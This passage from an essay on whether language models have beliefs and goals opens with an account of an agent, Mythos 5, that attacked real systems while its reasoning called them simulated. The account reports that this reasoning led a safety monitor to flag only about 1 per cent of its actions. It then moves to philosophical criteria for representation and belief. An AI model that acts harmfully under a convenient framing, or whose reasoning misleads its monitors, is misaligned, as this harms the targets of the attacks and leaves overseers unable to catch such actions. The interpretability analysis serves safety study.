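Anthropic used a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that translates activations into written descriptions, to look for beliefs that the models had not stated. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described its surroundings as simulated at 234 steps. At 44 of these (19 per cent), the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real, although nothing in the nearby reasoning raised that possibility. A separate tool compared activations with those that typically come before particular words. It detected activations associated with words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched text.

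Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, partly because the autoencoder can invent things. The model had also just processed output from real systems, so a description such as "the network is real" might reflect what the evidence looks like rather than what the model concluded from it. Running the autoencoder on a convincing simulation that the model correctly identifies as a simulation would show how often such descriptions appear without a hidden belief that the network is real.

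The three agents differ in how well their words, activations and actions agree:

| Agent | Belief it voiced | Belief decoded from activations | What changed its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | Sometimes that it is real | A plain statement that it is real, but not weaker signs |
| Internal research model | The internet is a replica | No sign of a hidden belief that its targets were real, though some signs of rationalising | A statement in its own reasoning that the company is real, or permission to give up |
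| Opus 4.7 | The company is real, and access is permitted | – | Being refused permission, but not further signs that the company is real |

For Mythos 5, none of the three reliably indicates the others. Anthropic did not steer the decoded signal in these analyses, so nobody knows whether strengthening it would have stopped the agent. That experiment would test whether the decoded belief affects the action, as Hua's did for type hints.

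The stated belief can have consequences even if it did not cause the agent's actions. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that checks transcripts for dangerous behaviour, and it flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. The monitor treated everything as simulated because of the agent's reasoning. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

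## When sensitivity counts as evidence of representation

Mythos 5 wrote that the internet was simulated, while a tool for reading its activations sometimes described the same systems as real. Whether the model believed either depends on what an internal state has to do to represent something, and what more it has to do to be a belief or a goal. Philosophers have proposed several sets of criteria. The drawer prompts are simple enough that we can show how these sets differ by inventing networks that meet one set and fail another.

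### From carrying information to being used

Researchers mean different things by "representation", and *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts these meanings into three levels. At the first, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or stored in a format the system could use. The retina's output carries information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to do a lot of work to extract it. At the third level, the state must affect what the system does.

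Suppose a network answers "box" to all four drawer prompts. Its final activation almost surely determines the whole prompt, including the key's location, so the network passes at the first level. It also passes at the second if a linear probe can read the location. It fails at the third if the location makes no difference to anything the network does.

Baker and colleagues don't treat the levels as a ranking. Third-level evidence may not settle what a state represents. Biologists have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to dark moving spots and triggers a strike, but they still debate whether its activity represents food or small moving objects. The third level also leaves out information that a system will use only later, such as a foreign phrase someone memorises by sound before learning the language. But a claim that a network *uses* a stated fact needs third-level evidence.

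Researchers can sometimes get such evidence by changing the input instead of editing activations. In some studies, frogs hunted cardboard cut-outs with the general shape and movement of worms just as they hunted real worms, which suggests that their hunting relies only on features the two share. Counterfactual prompts work the same way. If moving the key in the prompt changes the network's answer, the network must be using the location or something that changed with it.

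### Does a representation have to be capable of error?

In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able in principle to misrepresent the property. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) accepts versions of the first two criteria and rejects the third.

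Yetman defines information as mutual information,

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the average surprise at learning X, and H(X|Y) is the surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. The key is in the drawer in half of the four prompts, so its location has an entropy H of 1 bit. A direction in activation space that always matches the location carries the whole bit. A direction that encodes only the finished answer carries none, because "drawer" is the right answer equally often wherever the key is. Moving the key reverses this direction, so it is coherently sensitive to the location, but it does not represent the location.

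Representations, unlike natural signs, can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire isn't a mistake. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) makes the same distinction between information, which is always true, and representation, which may not be. A rock and a thermometer can both carry information about temperature, but only the thermometer can be wrong, because only it has the function of representing temperature.

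A network might use the shortcut of picking the first container mentioned after "key". Given "The drawer holds the key and the box holds the book", it stores "box" and opens the box. The stored state may misrepresent where the key is, or it may correctly represent the order of the words. If we consider only the information the state carries, the second reading fits better, because the state matches the word order perfectly. Calling the state wrong about the key requires an assumption about what the state is for.

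Baker and colleagues describe two ways to provide one. The first is to consider the system's task. If a brain area that responds to faces also responds to an electrical outlet, that response is a mistake given the task of identifying people. The second is to consider the state's effects. When a hand closes on thin air, some internal state is probably acting as it would if an object were there. Similarly, this network acts as it would if the key were in the box.

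Yetman objects that accuracy alone doesn't explain success or failure. A driver with a perfect map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they line it up the wrong way round, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well on them. Knowledge is also a problem for the third criterion, because it seems to be a kind of representation, yet nobody can know something false.

These examples show that accurate maps don't guarantee success, but they don't show that something incapable of error could be a representation, since both maps could be wrong and one mostly is. Similarly, a belief that counts as knowledge could have been false, in which case it wouldn't have been knowledge. The dispute matters less for beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) consider Harding's third criterion redundant for beliefs, because a model that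 labels claims as true or false can always mislabel one.

Yetman's account is stricter than Harding's about use. The system's behaviour must depend on the state in a way that fits the state's content, and this dependence must support behaviour that survives small changes in conditions. Suppose that editing a network's location direction changes only whether its answer ends with an exclamation mark. That effect does not fit the direction's content, which is about location. Or suppose the edit changes the answer correctly after "open the" but not after "look in the". This might satisfy Harding's criteria, which apply to one task at a time, but for Yetman a representation of the key's location should help with a range of tasks. The requirement that the effect fit the content is close to Pylyshyn's idea of coherence, applied to a single internal state.

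### What turns a representation into a belief

A system could represent the key as being in the drawer because it believes this, wants it to be so, or is supposing it for the sake of argument. Philosophers call believing, wanting and supposing *propositional attitudes*, and Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the search for them in AI systems *propositional interpretability*. This search has to identify both a proposition and the system's attitude to it. Identifying concepts is not enough, since "kill humans" and "don't kill humans" contain the same ones. The attitude matters because believing that a war has started is different from having that as a goal.

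Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. *Accuracy* means that the state is mostly right about facts the model should know. *Coherence* means that it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rewords a claim. *Uniformity* means that the same method of reading it works across subjects. *Use* means that it guides the output as a belief would. Invented networks can meet some of these and fail others:

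| Invented network | Meets | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scores "The key is in the drawer" correctly, but gives "The key is not in the drawer" the same score | Accuracy, on sentences without "not" | Coherence |
| Always puts the key in the wrong container, and scores every related sentence to match | Coherence | Accuracy |
| Gives true claims about objects in containers a high score, and true claims about people in rooms a low one | Accuracy and coherence within each subject | Uniformity |
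| Scores every claim correctly, then answers "box" regardless | Accuracy, coherence and uniformity | Use |

No criterion is sufficient alone. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where true statements tend to share other properties, such as being easy to verify online. They can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, a coherent system shouldn't accept both that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it isn't, although nobody knows which is true. But as with contrast-consistent search, a state can pass this test by tracking a property other than truth, such as being true in some imagined world. A state could also be uniform across subjects by tracking something else on all of them, such as how familiar a sentence sounds.

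It is difficult to test whether a model uses a belief, because the belief's effect depends on what else the model is doing. An agent that knows where the key is could use that knowledge to give Anna the key or to hide it from her. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends a newspaper to someone who wants to stay dry in the rain, the representation probably guides its advice. This is a better test than asking the model whether the sentence is true, because the model has to combine the claim with what the person wants.

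Gemma's refitted truth direction does poorly on uniformity because it reversed for statements about chakras but not for general facts. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if a direction reverses depending on the topic, reading it requires a different method.

Accuracy is an awkward criterion for experiments that deliberately tell a model something false. A model trained on 40,000 documents saying that cakes should be baked at 450°F has been given evidence for that claim, and it would be odd to deny that the model believes it just because it is false. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring *reasonable* beliefs instead of true ones, but decided that reasonableness is much harder to test. They allow that this criterion might suit models trained on specially prepared data. It also seems better suited to stated beliefs, because the experimenter controls the evidence and can work out what should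 follow from it.

Their criteria apply at a single moment, so they don't cover how a belief should change. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state that can't respond to evidence is not a belief, because people ought to revise a belief when faced with strong evidence against it, and nobody ought to do what they can't do. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that this doesn't rule out language models, because their activations change when the prompt supplies new information, even though their weights stay fixed during use. If both points are right, a memorised fact in the weights is not a belief, though the activations it produces might be. Coherent sensitivity to evidence would then be necessary for belief, but not sufficient.

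### Whether the state is supposed to be true

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) adds a condition about a state's purpose. Truth must be the state's standard of correctness, so that being false is enough to make it defective. You can imagine that you are the head chef at a French restaurant without making a mistake, but believing it when it's false would be a mistake, even if it made you more confident in the kitchen.

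They argue that a model trained only to predict text probably has no states whose purpose is to be true. Its states are supposed to help predict the next word. The model may represent the world in order to do so, but a simpler, false picture of the world would serve that purpose better if it made the predictions more accurate. Training that rewards truthful answers could give some states the further purpose of being true, and so could connecting the model to a camera or training it on text that people selected for being true.

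This condition explains why success on the drawer prompts cannot show that a model believes anything about a key. Anna and the key don't exist, so the state that encodes the key's location is correct if it matches the text. This makes the state more like imagining than believing.

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish between text that people chose because it was true and text that merely happens to be true. The condition therefore also has the odd consequence that two networks with identical weights could differ in whether they have beliefs, and no probe or patch could detect the difference.

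A comparison with evolution casts doubt on the argument about prediction. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, and that tracking the truth was a by-product. If human states that arose in this way can be beliefs, it is unclear why states that help a network predict text cannot be. Hofweber's team could answer that a false human belief is defective even when it helps someone reproduce. But that standard would have to come from something other than selection, and they would need to explain why it can't also apply to a text predictor. They acknowledge a related problem with human feedback, which may reward what the raters believe instead of what is true.

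### What a goal needs

Chalmers notes that probing doesn't obviously extend from beliefs to goals. To train a probe for beliefs about a board game, researchers can take the labels from the board, but for goals they need an independent way to know what the system is aiming at. Yetman's criteria don't cover goals, because they apply to states that are supposed to match the world, whereas a goal is something the system tries to make the world match.

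Anna's goal looks like an exception because the prompt states it. But a probe trained on those labels finds a fact about Anna, which the network could represent without having any goal of its own. To include the network's goal, let N be +1 if the network helps Anna and −1 if it works against her. With L for the location and G for what Anna wants, the answer becomes

L × G × N.

N is the same in all four prompts, so no probe could learn to detect it. It may not exist as an activation, just as the Sokoban network's goal seemed to be built into its weights.

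Adding "Stop Anna from getting what she wants" to half the prompts would make N vary. Reversing the corresponding activation should then reverse all four answers. A direction that merely made the network name the wrong container would also pass this test. The experimenter would therefore need to test the direction in new situations, such as ones where an agent that wanted to thwart Anna might hide the key or lie about where it is.

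Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Nobody can therefore test for one without assuming something about the other. For example, a model that fetches the useless key in the maze experiments may want something other than the shortest route, or it may want the shortest route and wrongly believe that it will need the key.

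Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. For a drawer prompt, the log might record a judgement that the key is in the drawer, a goal of getting it for Anna, and the action of opening the drawer. He finds that existing methods fall short. Researchers must train a separate probe for each proposition. Sparse autoencoders find many features at once, but these are mostly concepts rather than whole propositions. A model's written reasoning contains whole propositions and sometimes goals, but is often inaccurate about what the model is doing. The natural language autoencoder that Anthropic later used on Mythos 5 comes closer to a log because it produces open-ended descriptions, but these can include fabricated details.

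### Beliefs and goals as patterns of behaviour

All these tests look for an internal state. *Interpretationists*, including Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, think that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. *Dispositionalists* similarly think that believing something means being disposed to act as if it were true. People have long successfully explained one another's actions by beliefs and desires without seeing inside anyone's head. On these views, it matters that the maze model usually found a good route wherever the goal was, and it hardly matters that editing its activations at a single layer never changed its moves.

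Cappelen and Dever argue more directly that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Goldstein and Levinstein mention this argument in the 2026 version of their paper, but prefer to check models against existing theories. They think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but that it is still unclear whether the models' behaviour is stable enough for them to have beliefs and desires.

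The most serious objection considered is that slight changes in a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which is hard to reconcile with a single set of goals. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the agent asked to play chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem the model wrote the day before. This reply works less well for the two-sided script about consciousness, because it would require at least two agents in one conversation, while the role-play reading requires only one system playing two parts.

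The other reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it. Behaviour that looks unstable would then be evidence of lying. This could be true, but it makes the theory hard to test from behaviour alone, because a suitable goal could explain almost any answer.

Networks with different beliefs and goals can behave identically on the drawer prompts. Suppose one network represents the locations correctly and tries to help Anna, while another has them reversed and tries to work against her. The second network's two reversals cancel, since (−L) × G × (−1) = L × G, so both networks give the right answer to all four prompts. Asking the second network where the key is may not reveal the difference, because it might say the opposite of what it believes.

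Interpretationists could reply that there is no real difference between the two networks. They could also appeal to the *principle of charity*, which says to prefer interpretations that make most of a system's beliefs true. A third option is to examine the networks' internal states. The second network's supposed state for "key in the box" occurs exactly when the key is in the drawer in the text. By the information criterion, that state represents the key as in the drawer, and the network is neither mistaken nor hostile. The same reasoning applies to the always-wrong network in the table, which may use a reversed code. Chalmers observes that theories based only on use often leave such questions unsettled, and that philosophers increasingly combine use with information.

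Purely behavioural accounts also imply that Ned Block's imaginary conversation machine has beliefs, even though it only looks up each reply in a giant table of all possible exchanges. A table with four entries would be enough to answer the drawer prompts. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that real language models are not such tables, since they can memorise only a limited amount and they produce text that isn't in their training data. Broad success on new prompts is therefore good evidence that a model isn't just looking up answers.

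Herrmann and Levinstein recommended looking inside partly because the language models of 2024 gave researchers so little behaviour to interpret. Economists can measure people's beliefs by offering them bets, but a language model can't receive the winnings and might not care about them. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model directly whether a claim p is true and comparing the probabilities of its possible answers:

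credence(p) = P(assent) / [P(assent) + P(dissent)].

If a model would agree with probability 0.6, disagree with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoid the question, its credence is 0.75. The measure fails for a model that has learned to lie, as the paper acknowledges.

Today's agents produce far more behaviour, but it isn't always consistent. Mythos 5's answers about harm conflicted with its attacks, so an interpretationist has to decide which are better evidence of what it believed, or conclude that it had no settled belief.

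### Words and what they refer to

Some sceptics accept that language models respond sensibly to changes in text but deny that they respond to its meaning. The drawer prompts seem to support this view. Suppose a prompt said, "The dax is in the wug and the fep is in the blick. Anna wants the dax." A reader could name the right container without knowing what a dax is. A network could therefore pass every test based on the four prompts even if the word "key" meant nothing to it.

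Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate this objection with an intelligent octopus that listens to messages on a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns to imitate the islanders without ever seeing their surroundings. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it. The octopus can connect the new word to other words but not to an actual catapult, and hearing more messages would not change that.

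Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the connection to the world can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this text shapes the network. A barometer can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other. The octopus could also form hypotheses about what kind of world would produce such messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see. Many models now also process images, so an objection that assumes they process only text doesn't apply to them.

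There is also evidence that a network can learn how things are related from text that describes them. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, 60 examples that paired the names of colours with numerical colour codes. They tested it on codes from a different part of the spectrum. The correct name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when they paired names and codes at random. The figure was 36 per cent when they rotated the whole colour space, which changed every pairing but preserved the relations between colours. Memorised pairings can't easily explain this result. But Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone doesn't determine what words refer to, because different sets of things can be related in the same way.

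A network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello supports a similar conclusion. Probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, and editing the activations they read changed the network's moves to suit the altered board. The network therefore meets the criteria of information and use. Yetman adds that a network still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time when researchers left a quarter of the possible games out of training. It therefore isn't relying on a memorised table. However, the rules of Othello work much like a grammar that allows some sequences of moves and forbids others, as Goldstein and Levinstein concede, so these results are weaker evidence about whether a network can represent physical things.

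Scepticism is weaker when it rests only on the fact that models learn by predicting the next word. Millière and Buckner call this argument the *redescription fallacy* because it confuses the task a system was trained on with everything the system does. They give more weight to the suggestion that models succeed mainly on cases close to their training examples, since superficial changes in wording can sharply reduce performance.

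This version makes testable predictions. If a model responds to meaning, its answer should stay the same when a sentence is reworded but change when "not" is added. In the experiments on false capitals, the largest Pythia model mostly passed the negation test, while Qwen3-14B did badly on the rewording test. Researchers could also add to the drawer prompts that the drawer is locked and its only key is inside. A model that uses information about what keys do should no longer give opening the drawer as a way to get the key, while a model that has learned only to match objects with containers would still answer "drawer".
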